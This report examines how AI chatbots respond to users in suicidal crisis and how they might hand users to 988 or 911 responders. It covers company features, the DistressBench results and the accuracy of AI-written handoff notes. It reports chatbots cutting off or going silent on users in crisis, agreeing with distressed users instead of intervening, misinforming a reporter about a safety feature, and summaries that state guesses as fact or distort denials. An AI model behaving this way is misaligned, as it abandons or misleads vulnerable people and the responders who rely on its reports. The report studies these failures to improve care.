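Other rules assume a phone line. AI systems can place calls, but one that dialed 911 from a company's office would reach the center that serves the office. To reach the right center, the company would need the same imperfect database of administrative numbers that 988 centers use. Calls to 988 have a similar problem because the network routes them by the caller's area, not by the location of the person the caller is worried about. The call-back number on NENA's list is also hard to supply, because someone who knows the case has to answer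 it at any hour.

The rule that one worker keeps talking while another calls suits an AI service rather well, because a chatbot could continue the conversation while a staff member phones for help. OpenAI already has trained staff who review conversations before it alerts a trusted contact, though making emergency calls would be a different job. If the user tells the chatbot that they have moved or that someone else has arrived, the staff member would need to know immediately and update the 911 center. The chatbot should not promise that help is coming until the staff member has confirmed it.

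AI services are furthest from meeting the rules that depend on agreements. The standard requires a 911 center to confirm receipt when a 988 center relays a chat, but not when a technology company does. It also doesn't require 911 centers to tell a company whether crews found its user. The chatbot can ask the user whether anyone has come, a method the 988 Lifeline also uses. If the user stops replying, the company would have to rely on a hospital, a clinician or a 911 center that has no obligation to talk to it.

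The closest existing role for a company is the third party. The 988 Lifeline's guide defines a third-party conversation as one with someone concerned about a person in crisis, which could describe a company employee. The counselor would ask for the details of the risk, the caller's relationship to the person, and contact details for both. They would then try to reach the person directly, ideally through a three-way conversation. But the guidance seems meant for calls from friends and relatives. It suggests asking the third party to watch over the person or take them to an emergency room, which an employee in another state cannot do. The counselor would also need a way to reach the user, which would have to be the chat itself if the user has given no phone number.

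An agreement with 988 looks more achievable than agreements with thousands of 911 centers. The network has a single national administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health (2026), which announced in May 2026 that it would continue in that role under a new five-year agreement. If an AI service could bring a 988 counselor into a chat and send them a handoff note, the counselor could assess the person and decide whether 911 was necessary. The center could then use its existing relationships with emergency services. A suicide attempt in progress may leave no time for this, so the AI service would also need a way to reach 911 directly.

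## What do AI chatbots do now when a user is in danger?

When a user seems suicidal, the large AI chatbots display a helpline and leave the user to contact it. This is still a cold referral, even though contacting the helpline may now take only one tap. OpenAI and Meta also alert some teenagers' parents, and OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact. As of late 2026, none of the large companies describes a warm handoff from its chatbot to a counselor.

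### Helplines on the screen

The helpline message often comes from a system separate from the model that writes the replies. On Claude.ai, Anthropic runs a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. When it flags one, a banner with crisis services appears. Under Anthropic's written protocol, the banner should also appear for fiction about suicide and for users who want to help someone else. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message, such as "Help is available", that can appear in response to what the user typed or a page they opened in OpenAI's browser.

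Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe two levels of response in Google's Gemini. A user who may need information about mental health sees a general help module. If the conversation suggests a suicidal crisis, Gemini shows a "one-touch" card from which the user can call, text or chat with a hotline. The card's offer of help stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

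Claude's banner, by contrast, does not reappear for about two hours after the user has seen it, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. This probably spares a novelist from repeated warnings, but Google's choice seems better for someone in crisis, who may not be ready to call when the number first appears.

ChatGPT and Claude both get their helplines from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory and selects services by the user's location. An outdated number in that directory, or a correction to it, could therefore reach users of several chatbots at once. Claude also links to a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. Users can complete the plan anonymously in about five minutes, for example while waiting for a counselor. Anthropic warns that the plan is not a substitute for crisis support.

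Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sends conversations to the helplines. This protects users who want to stay anonymous, but the counselor starts with no information even when the user would have shared some. Neither company describes an option to send a summary.

Practice at smaller companies is harder to judge. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, told the crisis-care publication CrisisTalk that it also works with ThroughLine. But when CrisisTalk's reporter tested a Character.AI companion, she needed several clicks to reach the resources. In her test of ChatGPT, the text version offered mental health resources but voice mode did not. That test used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default model. CHAI's *Urgent Help and Support Services* describes a companion app that scans every message for self-harm. When the app detects it, the app refuses to reply or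 substitutes a safer reply, and it refers users who say they intend to harm themselves to crisis services.

Some chatbots, such as Wysa and Woebot, are made specifically for mental health. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that general-purpose chatbots have far more users and are what many people in crisis turn to by default.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said it was exploring a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, ideally before a crisis. This could become a warm handoff if ChatGPT also briefed the professional. OpenAI warned that building the network would take time, and its current help page on crisis support still points users to outside helplines, directories and clinics.

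### Alerts to parents and emergency services

Parental alerts are the first widely available feature in which the AI company, rather than the user, contacts another person. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the alerts in ChatGPT, which require a parent and teenager to link their accounts. If automated systems detect possible self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out.

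Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced a similar feature for Meta AI in July 2026. The feature began in the US, UK, Australia and Canada, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, and Meta planned to extend it worldwide by the end of the year. Staff check every conversation the AI flags before an alert goes out, and the parent also receives expert advice on talking to their child.

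OpenAI and Meta both accept that some alerts will be false alarms. Meta goes further and alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. A parent can find out more by asking, so a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. But it could do much more harm if the teenager is afraid of the parent, or if teenagers stop making ambiguous remarks because they learn that their parents will be told. The alerts also protect only families who have set them up. A teenager can unlink their ChatGPT account, although OpenAI then tells the parent.

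Companies have been slower to contact emergency services. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people but was not referring cases of self-harm, because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. A month later, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent.

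Meta is building a way to alert emergency services about users of any age whose conversations with Meta AI suggest an imminent risk of suicide. In 2025, it made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide about posts on Facebook and Instagram, so a technology company can evidently get a report to first responders despite the difficulty of finding the right 911 center. However, Meta does not report how many people the responders found or how many of them were in danger.

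### Trusted Contact

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026 for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* and the launch announcement describe the following steps.

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives their email address and, ideally, a phone number. OpenAI sends that person an invitation that explains the role.

2. The contact has one week to accept and does not need a ChatGPT account. If they decline or do not answer, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else.

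3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.

4. If they detect it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.

5. A small team of trained staff reviews the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.

6. If the reviewers agree that the situation may be serious, the contact receives a short alert by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

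OpenAI's sample alert names the user and tells the contact that the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It asks the contact to reach out and warns that the system may have misunderstood. It includes no transcript and nothing about whether the user has a plan.

The fourth step is the best part of the design because the user learns about the alert before the contact does and has a chance to tell a friend in their own words. OpenAI promises that unless the user gets a notice, nobody will review the conversation and the contact will not get an alert. However, OpenAI does not ask for permission at this point, since the user agreed to alerts when they set up the feature. Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who objects could presumably do so before the review ends, but OpenAI does not explain what would happen then.

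The contact has to work out how serious the danger is. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises them to ask plainly about suicide, which research shows does not increase suicidal thoughts, and then whether the person means to act soon. If they cannot get through, they should try another way or ask someone else to check, and call emergency services if they think the danger is immediate. This is good advice, but a contact who sees the alert at midnight cannot tell from it whether they can wait until morning.

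OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. The review can take up to an hour and the contact may not notice the email that follows, so it would be far too slow for a suicide attempt in progress. It makes more sense for someone whose suicidal thoughts come and go over days or weeks and who has a friend they would want alerted.

The scope of the feature may also have narrowed. OpenAI said at launch that the feature would respond to talk of self-harm, but the current help page mentions only suicide. If the practice changed along with the wording, conversations with people who injure themselves but do not want to die might no longer lead to an alert.

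Users also have to know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter who already used ChatGPT checked with her editor and several other users, and ChatGPT had not told any of them about the feature. A colleague then created a new account, and the app did not mention it during setup. When the reporter asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of a different app, and only confirmed that the feature existed after she insisted.

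OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. That is a bad time to start setup, because the contact must accept an invitation before any alert can go out. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before an emergency. OpenAI could do this during account setup, as a doctor's office asks new patients for an emergency contact. The company reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures.

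The experts NPR interviewed disagreed somewhat about who would use the feature. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the setup simple, though she thought it might be harder for someone very upset. Her organization had run focus groups with members of its peer support groups for people living with suicidal thoughts, and they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, expected more reluctance from people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden. She also doubted that a chatbot could replace a trained clinician in helping someone decide whom to name. If both are right, the feature will mostly help people who have already told someone.

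### How good are the chatbots' own replies?

Banners and alerts depend on detecting danger. While the user decides whether to call, the chatbot's reply may be the only support they have. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots recognize danger and respond to it. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations for AI models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Of these, 299 had one user message and nearly all the rest had three.

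Each conversation had its own checklist, averaging about ten items. An AI model drafted most of the checklists, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added many of their own. They also weighted each item from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A reply's score was the weight of the items it satisfied divided by the total weight. Three AI models judged each reply by majority vote, and in a sample of 75 conversations they agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

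The researchers tested 25 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Example replies prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist while they worked.

In 35.3% of conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, its reply missed at least one action on the checklist for connecting the user to help, such as naming the appropriate crisis service. This result drew the most attention. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article about the study, carried a summary saying that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". That is too strong, because a reply could miss an action and still give a helpline.

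Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these incomplete responses. In 94.5% of them, the model had offered some route to human help at some point in the conversation, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the final reply offered no route. If the sample is representative, the final reply had no referral in about 6% of all conversations in which a model recognized the crisis, and about 2% had no referral at any point. These failures are serious, but generic or incomplete referrals are more common.

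Models did much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The median model met 94.5% of the weighted criteria for avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those for not moralizing, but 70.3% of those for connecting users to resources and only 46% of those for de-escalation. Replies were no better when users were acting on suicidal thoughts than when they were only having them.

The researchers showed 22 of the models pairs of replies, one of which satisfied an item that the model had missed. Most of the lost score came from items where the model could identify that reply but did not consider it the better message, so a lack of ability alone does not explain the omissions. When the missing item concerned resources, the model's written explanation gave reasons for leaving it out 39% of the time. The clinicians may have asked for too much in some of these cases, a question Rein and colleagues leave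 open.

The scores need some caution. Longer replies tended to score higher, and the top model's replies were typically 747 words long, more than twice the median across models. Adjusting for length moved that model from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis may not read that much, so a model could improve its score while becoming harder to use. The conversations were also simulated, and the checklists assumed US services.

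The test also left out the banners and cards in the companies' apps. A Claude.ai user could receive a reply with no helpline and still see one in a banner, so the study may overstate how often users of the main apps see no referral. But a banner cannot de-escalate a conversation. Anthropic also describes its automatic detection as part of its own consumer app, so another company that builds a product on the same model may have to add its own detection.

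Other evaluations suggest that models are improving but still miss indirect signs. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. But most were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a separate test of 300 role plays designed by clinicians, in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. People who hint at suicide may therefore be the least likely to trigger a referral or an alert.

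### Is it enough to refuse and refer?

For years, the cautious response to a suicidal user was to refuse to discuss the subject and give a hotline number. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot effectively abandons the user in a crisis if it cuts off a conversation in which it could have helped, and that this may itself be harmful. The chatbot stops responding just after the user has told it something they may never have told a person. The number may not help, since some people avoid hotlines.

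Tests show that some chatbots still end the conversation or fail to reply when a user is in danger. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots' poor responses included ending the conversation and telling users to seek help without giving a number. In Rein and colleagues' test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide, so the filter responsible was not well targeted at the most dangerous cases. A safety test that checked only for harmful content would have counted all these empty responses as successes. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model, and users of the Claude app may never encounter it.

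One reason for caution about having chatbots stay with the user is that this leads to long conversations, where chatbots can be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. DistressBench also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers deliberately tried to make one Google model fail. The model failed in 18 of them, most often by agreeing with the user when it should have intervened. These conversations show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because the testers were trying to cause failures and used only one model.

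Common Sense Media's testers praised the crisis resources Claude gave when users signaled self-harm, but concluded that a general-purpose assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. They recommended that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support at all.

Another reason is that nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the user. Clinicians have a duty of care, use structured procedures to assess risk, and work under enforceable rules about when they must act. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) notes that the mandatory reporting rules for human therapists did not bind ChatGPT. A chatbot that sounds like a counselor could lead a user to believe wrongly that someone is looking after them.

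Companies also have to consider liability. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* discusses Google's new hotline card alongside lawsuits alleging that Google, OpenAI and others design chatbots that lead users to self-harm. A company facing such claims has a reason to keep its chatbot's replies short and its hotline number prominent. This argument is weaker than the other two because the reply that is easiest to defend in court may not be the safest for the user.

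These concerns are reasons for a chatbot not to try to provide therapy, but it doesn't have to end the conversation to refuse to give dangerous information. The companies increasingly accept this in principle. Anthropic wants Claude to remain supportive while encouraging users to seek human help, and Meta is using clinicians' feedback to stop Meta AI from ending conversations too abruptly.

One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested a more modest role for chatbots, acting like a "gatekeeper". In suicide prevention, a gatekeeper is a member of the public who has learned to ask someone directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. Gatekeepers do not diagnose or treat anyone. The role suits current models fairly well, since they usually recognize a crisis and seldom say anything harmful. However, their poor record on de-escalation suggests that persuasion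 would be the hardest part for them.

A gatekeeper can normally stay with the person in danger until someone else has taken over. But a chatbot that displays a helpline gets no confirmation that the user called or that anyone answered, so there is no point at which it can safely end the conversation.

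## What should the responder be told about the conversation?

Before a responder joins, an AI system can send them nothing, a short note with fixed fields, a prose summary, or the full transcript. The short note is usually best, as long as it is mostly in the user's own words and the user has had a chance to correct it. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff hand over patients every day and researchers have counted the errors.

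### Comparing the options

A 20-minute chat can easily run to 3,000 words, because chatbots tend to write much more than their users. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for adults, that takes more than 12 minutes to read.

| What the responder gets | Reading time | Omissions | Invented details | Privacy | What the user must repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Everything | None | The user decides what to tell | Everything |
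| Short structured note | Under a minute | Some background, but empty fields show the gaps | Few, if the fields hold quotations | A small disclosure that the user can check | Mainly whether they are safe now |
| AI-written summary | A minute or two | Hard to spot, because prose reads smoothly over a gap | The most likely of the four | Depends on what the AI chooses to include | Little, if the summary is right |
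| Full transcript | Over 12 minutes | Only what the user never typed | None added, but the chatbot's own mistakes remain | Exposes everything, including details about other people | Little, if the responder reads it |

Sending the responder nothing gives the user the most control, and it is what happens when ChatGPT or Claude shows a helpline. Control matters because people tell chatbots things that they avoid telling a person. Among the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 53% had turned to AI partly because they worried about being judged or misunderstood, and 21.3% partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. A counselor who receives nothing also can't be misled by the chatbot's mistakes. However, the user then has to repeat the hardest things to a stranger.

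A note can spare the user from retelling what led to their situation. The counselor should still ask again whether the user is safe, because the answer may have changed since they typed it.

The transcript contains everything the user typed, but the responder may not have time to read it. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE, a Google chatbot, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary. In 16 of the 60 surveys doctors returned, they said they had no chance to read either before the visit.

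A crisis counselor has far less time than those doctors and may be talking to several people at once. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan et al., 2026) studied a WhatsApp crisis line in India where counselors can ask an AI "copilot" to draft replies. One experienced counselor often handled up to three clients at the same time. A newer one preferred to concentrate fully on a high-risk client and write the reply themselves instead of waiting for the copilot. Neither seems likely to read 3,000 words before replying.

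But the same study shows that small details can matter. One counselor said the copilot had picked up on the absence of a client's husband, and that this changed their "whole perspective". So it's worth keeping the transcript available. A responder could start with the note and, if the user has agreed, open the few messages around an unclear quotation.

### What structured handoffs achieve in hospitals

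The best-known structured handoff is I-PASS, which doctors use at shift changes. As *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (2025) explains, the letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness, and synthesis by receiver. Situational awareness covers what might go wrong and what to do about it. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates what they heard so the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

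*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports the main test of I-PASS. Researchers measured error rates across 10,740 admissions in nine hospitals, before and after resident physicians adopted the program. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an avoidable error harms the patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions.

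Adverse events that nobody could have prevented hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100). This makes it more likely that better handoffs caused the improvement, since healthier patients would probably have had fewer adverse events of both kinds. The structure hardly lengthened spoken handoffs, which took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The study had no control group, though, and only six of the nine hospitals had a significant fall in errors. The hospitals also trained their residents, had senior doctors observe handoffs, and ran a campaign to keep the practice going, so a company that copied the five headings into a template would be using only part of what the researchers tested.

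A template also can't supply the synthesis, which requires two people. Golob, Evans and colleagues (2024) found in *Patient Panel Handoffs for New Interns in Internal Medicine Residency Continuity Clinics* that new doctors who met or video-called their predecessors reported fewer near-misses and adverse events from poor handoffs than those who did not. This is weak evidence, because the researchers did not assign doctors at random and asked only for their impressions. But a counselor can do something similar with little effort, by starting with a one-sentence summary of what they have understood and asking the user whether it is right.

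### How accurate are AI-written notes?

A language model can fill in a form or write a summary within seconds. Clinicians usually rate the results as useful but find more errors in them than in notes written by people. Most of the studies, even those published in 2026, used models that are now well out of date, so the kinds of error are a better guide for designers than the exact rates.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which Meta's Llama 2 wrote notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a hospital ward. Three emergency physicians compared the AI's notes for 50 patients with notes written by physicians. They found incorrect content at a rate of 9.6% in the AI's notes and 2.0% in the physicians'. The AI's notes contained few invented details, none of them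 dangerous. The more serious problems were missing information and faulty logic.

Hartman and colleagues also scored the notes with software that measures how closely a summary matches a reference text or its sources. The AI's notes scored higher than the human-written ones, even though physicians preferred the latter. A company that wants to know whether its handoff notes work will therefore have to ask counselors and dispatchers to judge them.

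The closest parallel to a chatbot's handoff note is a study by Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, in which GPT-4o summarized 31 phone calls between doctors arranging to transfer patients with suspected heart attacks. Resident physicians listened to the calls and gave the summaries an average of 4.6 out of 5. The lowest scores, 4.4, were for thoroughness and for freedom from hallucinations, which are details with no basis in the source. The raters often disagreed. A cardiologist had also selected calls that contained all the key information, so a rambling chatbot conversation would be harder to summarize.

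In several studies, the AI left out information more often than it made it up. Wrenn and colleagues' raters reported more omissions than plain errors. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries of patients' records, and the inaccuracies they reported more often involved missing or confusing information than hallucinations. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026) found that 6.8% of AI summaries at a Dutch hospital scored poorly for completeness, because of omissions rather than fabrications.

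*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cites larger numbers from Asgari and colleagues, who checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 15-sentence summary would have about a one in five chance of containing at least one. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

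Mental health seems to be harder for AI to summarize than heart attacks. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) compared reports on six simulated interviews, written by software built on GPT-4 and by the clinicians who had conducted them. The AI's reports were right on 78% of items and the clinicians' on 94%. On average, the AI left out 33.5 items per report and the clinicians 6.3. The AI matched the clinicians on family history but did much worse on the patient's current mental state, which matters most to a crisis counselor.

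The software had to fill in a form with set headings, so structure alone does not prevent these errors. It even put some information under the wrong heading, such as a patient's psychiatric symptoms under medical history. This study's sample was tiny and its patients were actors, but *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026) also found weaknesses in AI summaries of conversations with patients, which were worse than human ones at capturing personal and emotional information and what the patients valued.

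### How a summary can mislead

A summary can present a possibility as a fact. In some of Wrenn and colleagues' calls, a doctor mentioned a drug they were considering or had ready, and the AI's summary listed it as given. The AI also inferred whether patients were stable from their vital signs or from a remark that they looked pale. The raters did not call these inferences wrong, but the summaries did not distinguish them from what the doctor had said.

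Telling an AI not to guess may not stop it from guessing. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues, 2026), researchers told GPT-3.5 to rewrite psychiatrists' notes in friendlier language and to include only what the notes stated explicitly. Of the 20 rewritten notes they checked closely, 19 contained speculation. For instance, when a psychiatrist noted that the patient's regular doctor was going on vacation, the AI added that this might affect the patient's care. GPT-3.5 is very old and newer models follow instructions better, but a plausible addition is still hard for a hurried reader to notice.

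Summaries can also omit or narrow a denial. In one of Gülegen and colleagues' interviews, the clinician recorded that the patient had passive wishes to be dead but "No suicidal thoughts or plans", while the AI wrote "Suicidality is present". A responder who read only the AI's words might treat someone who needs a conversation as an emergency. In a subtler case reported by Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues, a psychiatrist's "No suicidality", which covers thoughts, intentions and behavior, was narrowed to a statement that the patient did not express suicidal thoughts.

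A change of mind is easy to lose in a summary because it depends on the order of events. Two of Wrenn and colleagues' 31 summaries put events in the wrong order, and seven included times that the AI had inferred. The software in Gülegen and colleagues' study compressed each interview in segments of about five minutes before combining them, which could separate a patient's denial from the moment they took it back.

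Another danger is attributing something to the wrong person. Eight of Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues' 20 notes contained such an error. In one note from the wider study, a patient's difficulty setting boundaries with her mother was recorded as her father's. In a note for a dispatcher, the same error could misidentify who has a weapon.

Professional language can make a casual exchange seem like an assessment. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) describes a clinician who asked a patient about hearing voices. The AI wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The clinician liked the translation, but the paper warns that such wording may suggest that a clinician explicitly checked for a symptom when they did not. If a chatbot's note included "denies suicidal intent", a counselor could reasonably assume that the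 chatbot had asked about it, when the user may only have typed "I'm fine".

Finally, the AI's judgment of risk can influence the responder's. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluated an AI that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. The AI made harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final records. It also removed risks from the clinicians' original plans in 118 encounters, so it may have done more good than harm. But the clinicians did not reliably filter out bad advice, even though they had met their patients. A counselor who sees "low risk" before the first message has even less information to check that rating against.

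A chatbot's risk rating is better used to decide how quickly someone opens the conversation than placed at the top of the note. I-PASS does begin with severity, but that rating comes from a doctor who is responsible for the patient. The note can give the facts behind the chatbot's rating, much as NENA asks for specific reasons for judging a risk imminent.

### Writing a better note

The most useful safeguard is to quote the user on anything that affects their safety. Wrenn and colleagues suggest including quotations so that doctors can check critical information against the transcript. In a text chat, software can also confirm that each quotation matches what the user typed word for word, and reject any that do not. This check prevents invented quotations but not selective ones, so if the user said different things at different times, the note should quote both.

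The note should either leave out the AI's inferences or put them in a separate, labeled field. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly recommends labeling the next steps that software agents suggest, to show that they are not decisions. One or two inferences are enough for a crisis counselor. If an inference matters, the chatbot can often ask the user whether it is true.

Timestamps show the responder how recent each statement is and which came last. Chatbots have an advantage over phone calls here, because software can copy the timestamp on each message instead of having the AI work it out. Copying is worthwhile even with good models. AMIE told one of Brodeur and colleagues' patients that a past operation was in the future, and the doctor supervising the chat had to correct it. A timestamp only shows when the user typed the message, so if they wrote "since Sunday", the note should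 keep those words.

The responder should be told what the AI does not know, which is almost as important as what it does know. The handoff should distinguish between questions the user answered with a no, questions they did not answer, and questions the chatbot never asked. A summary can easily merge all three into "no history of suicide attempts".

AI is fairly good at finding gaps that someone has stated openly, but it often misses vaguer ones. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested GPT-5.2 on artificial conversations between nurses at a change of shift. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when a model misses items or flags the wrong ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.84 at finding plain admissions of ignorance, such as a nurse not knowing a patient's allergies, but only 0.41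 at finding uncertainty of every kind, including hedges, vague times, secondhand reports and tasks that nobody clearly owned.

The task was hard for people too, as the two nurses who labeled the conversations agreed on uncertain passages only slightly more than chance. A designer should therefore not rely on the AI to notice everything vague. Starting from a fixed list of questions a counselor will have and marking each as answered or not is safer. Conway and colleagues' results support this, since GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at detecting which items on a nursing checklist had come up.

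The last safeguard is to let the user read the note before it goes out. AMIE summarized its understanding for patients and invited corrections before it discussed possible diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues did not test how many errors this caught, but the user is the only person who can spot a false statement about their own life at that stage. Review also suits what users want. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants rated seven qualities of an AI that offers emotional support, with honesty about uncertainty and openness about the limits of privacy as the two most important and warmth as the least.

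Reading and correcting a note takes effort, and someone in distress may approve it without looking. Keeping the note short helps, as does showing it while the user is already waiting for a counselor. If a counselor answers before the user finishes checking the note, the system should connect them immediately and mark the note as unchecked. When someone is about to act on suicidal thoughts, the system should skip the review.

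### A worked example

Dana is an invented user in Dayton, Ohio. At 11:40 p.m. she asks a chatbot to improve her résumé and mentions that she lost her job three weeks ago. She lives with her brother and has not told him. At 11:49 she writes that everyone would be better off without her, and the chatbot asks whether she is thinking about suicide. She says yes. She says she has no plan, but takes that back five minutes later. She describes a painful event from years ago that she has never told her family about. By midnight she has agreed to chat with a counselor.

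A careless AI summary might read: "Dana is at high risk of suicide because of job loss. She denies having a plan. Her brother is with her." This sounds competent, but it gives no reasons for the risk rating, and the cause is a guess. The denial is out of date. Dana said she lives with her brother, but she didn't say he is home tonight. The summary also omits that she said she won't do anything tonight.

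The better note below has under 200 words, which a counselor can read in less than a minute.

| Field | What the counselor sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Name and town | Dana, in Dayton (as she typed them) | The counselor can greet her and would know which area's 911 center to call |
| Suicidal thoughts | 11:49 p.m.: "They'd all be better off without me." 11:50, when the chatbot asked about suicide: "Yes, on and off since Sunday." | This is the reason for the handoff, in words the counselor can return to |
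| Plan | 11:52: "No, nothing like that." 11:57: "Actually, I have thought about how." She did not say how. | The second answer replaces the first, and the counselor can see that she found it hard to say |
| Tonight | 11:58: "I'm not going to do anything tonight." | Leaving out the denial would exaggerate the danger, but the counselor should ask again |
| Alcohol | 11:58: "a couple of glasses of wine" | Alcohol can make people more impulsive, and she may still be drinking |
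| Background | Lost her job three weeks ago. Lives with her brother, who does not know. | She need not explain it again, and the counselor won't mention the job to him |
| Please avoid | She described a painful event from years ago and does not want to discuss it again tonight. | The counselor knows not to press her, without learning what happened |
| Wishes | Wants to chat with a counselor. Does not want police. | The counselor knows what she agreed to and what might make her leave |
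| Done so far | The chatbot gave her the 988 number at 11:51. She says she has not called. | The counselor won't offer the number as if it were new |
| Not known | Chatbot did not ask: past attempts, whether she has the means to act, whether her brother is home. No street address. | These are the first things to find out |
| AI's guess | The job loss may be the main pressure. Dana has not said so. | It could help the counselor start, but it is the first line to cut |
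| Checked | Dana read this at 12:01 a.m. and corrected one line. | The counselor knows that she has seen it and can mention it openly |

The line Dana corrected had said her brother was with her. The note leaves out a risk rating, for the reasons above, and the résumé, which has no bearing on her safety. It also omits the chatbot's replies, except the two that help the counselor understand what Dana has already heard.

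The "please avoid" field is the most debatable because it reveals that something happened, which Dana might prefer to keep to herself. But without it, an ordinary question about her past could lead to the event. Dana reads the note before it goes to the counselor, so she can delete the line.

Now suppose that the counselor has not yet joined when Dana writes, at 12:04, that she is about to kill herself. She then stops replying. A staff member at the chatbot company phones the 911 center in Dayton with a shorter version:

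- At 12:04 a.m. Dana typed that she was about to kill herself. She has not replied since.
- She typed that she is in Dayton. We have no street address.
- Dana is the name she typed. We have a phone number from her account and have not checked it.
- She said she had drunk some wine. She lives with her brother, who may or may not be home. We did not ask about weapons.
- She asked us not to involve police. The chatbot told her at 12:05 that we were calling 911.
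- The staff member's name and direct number.

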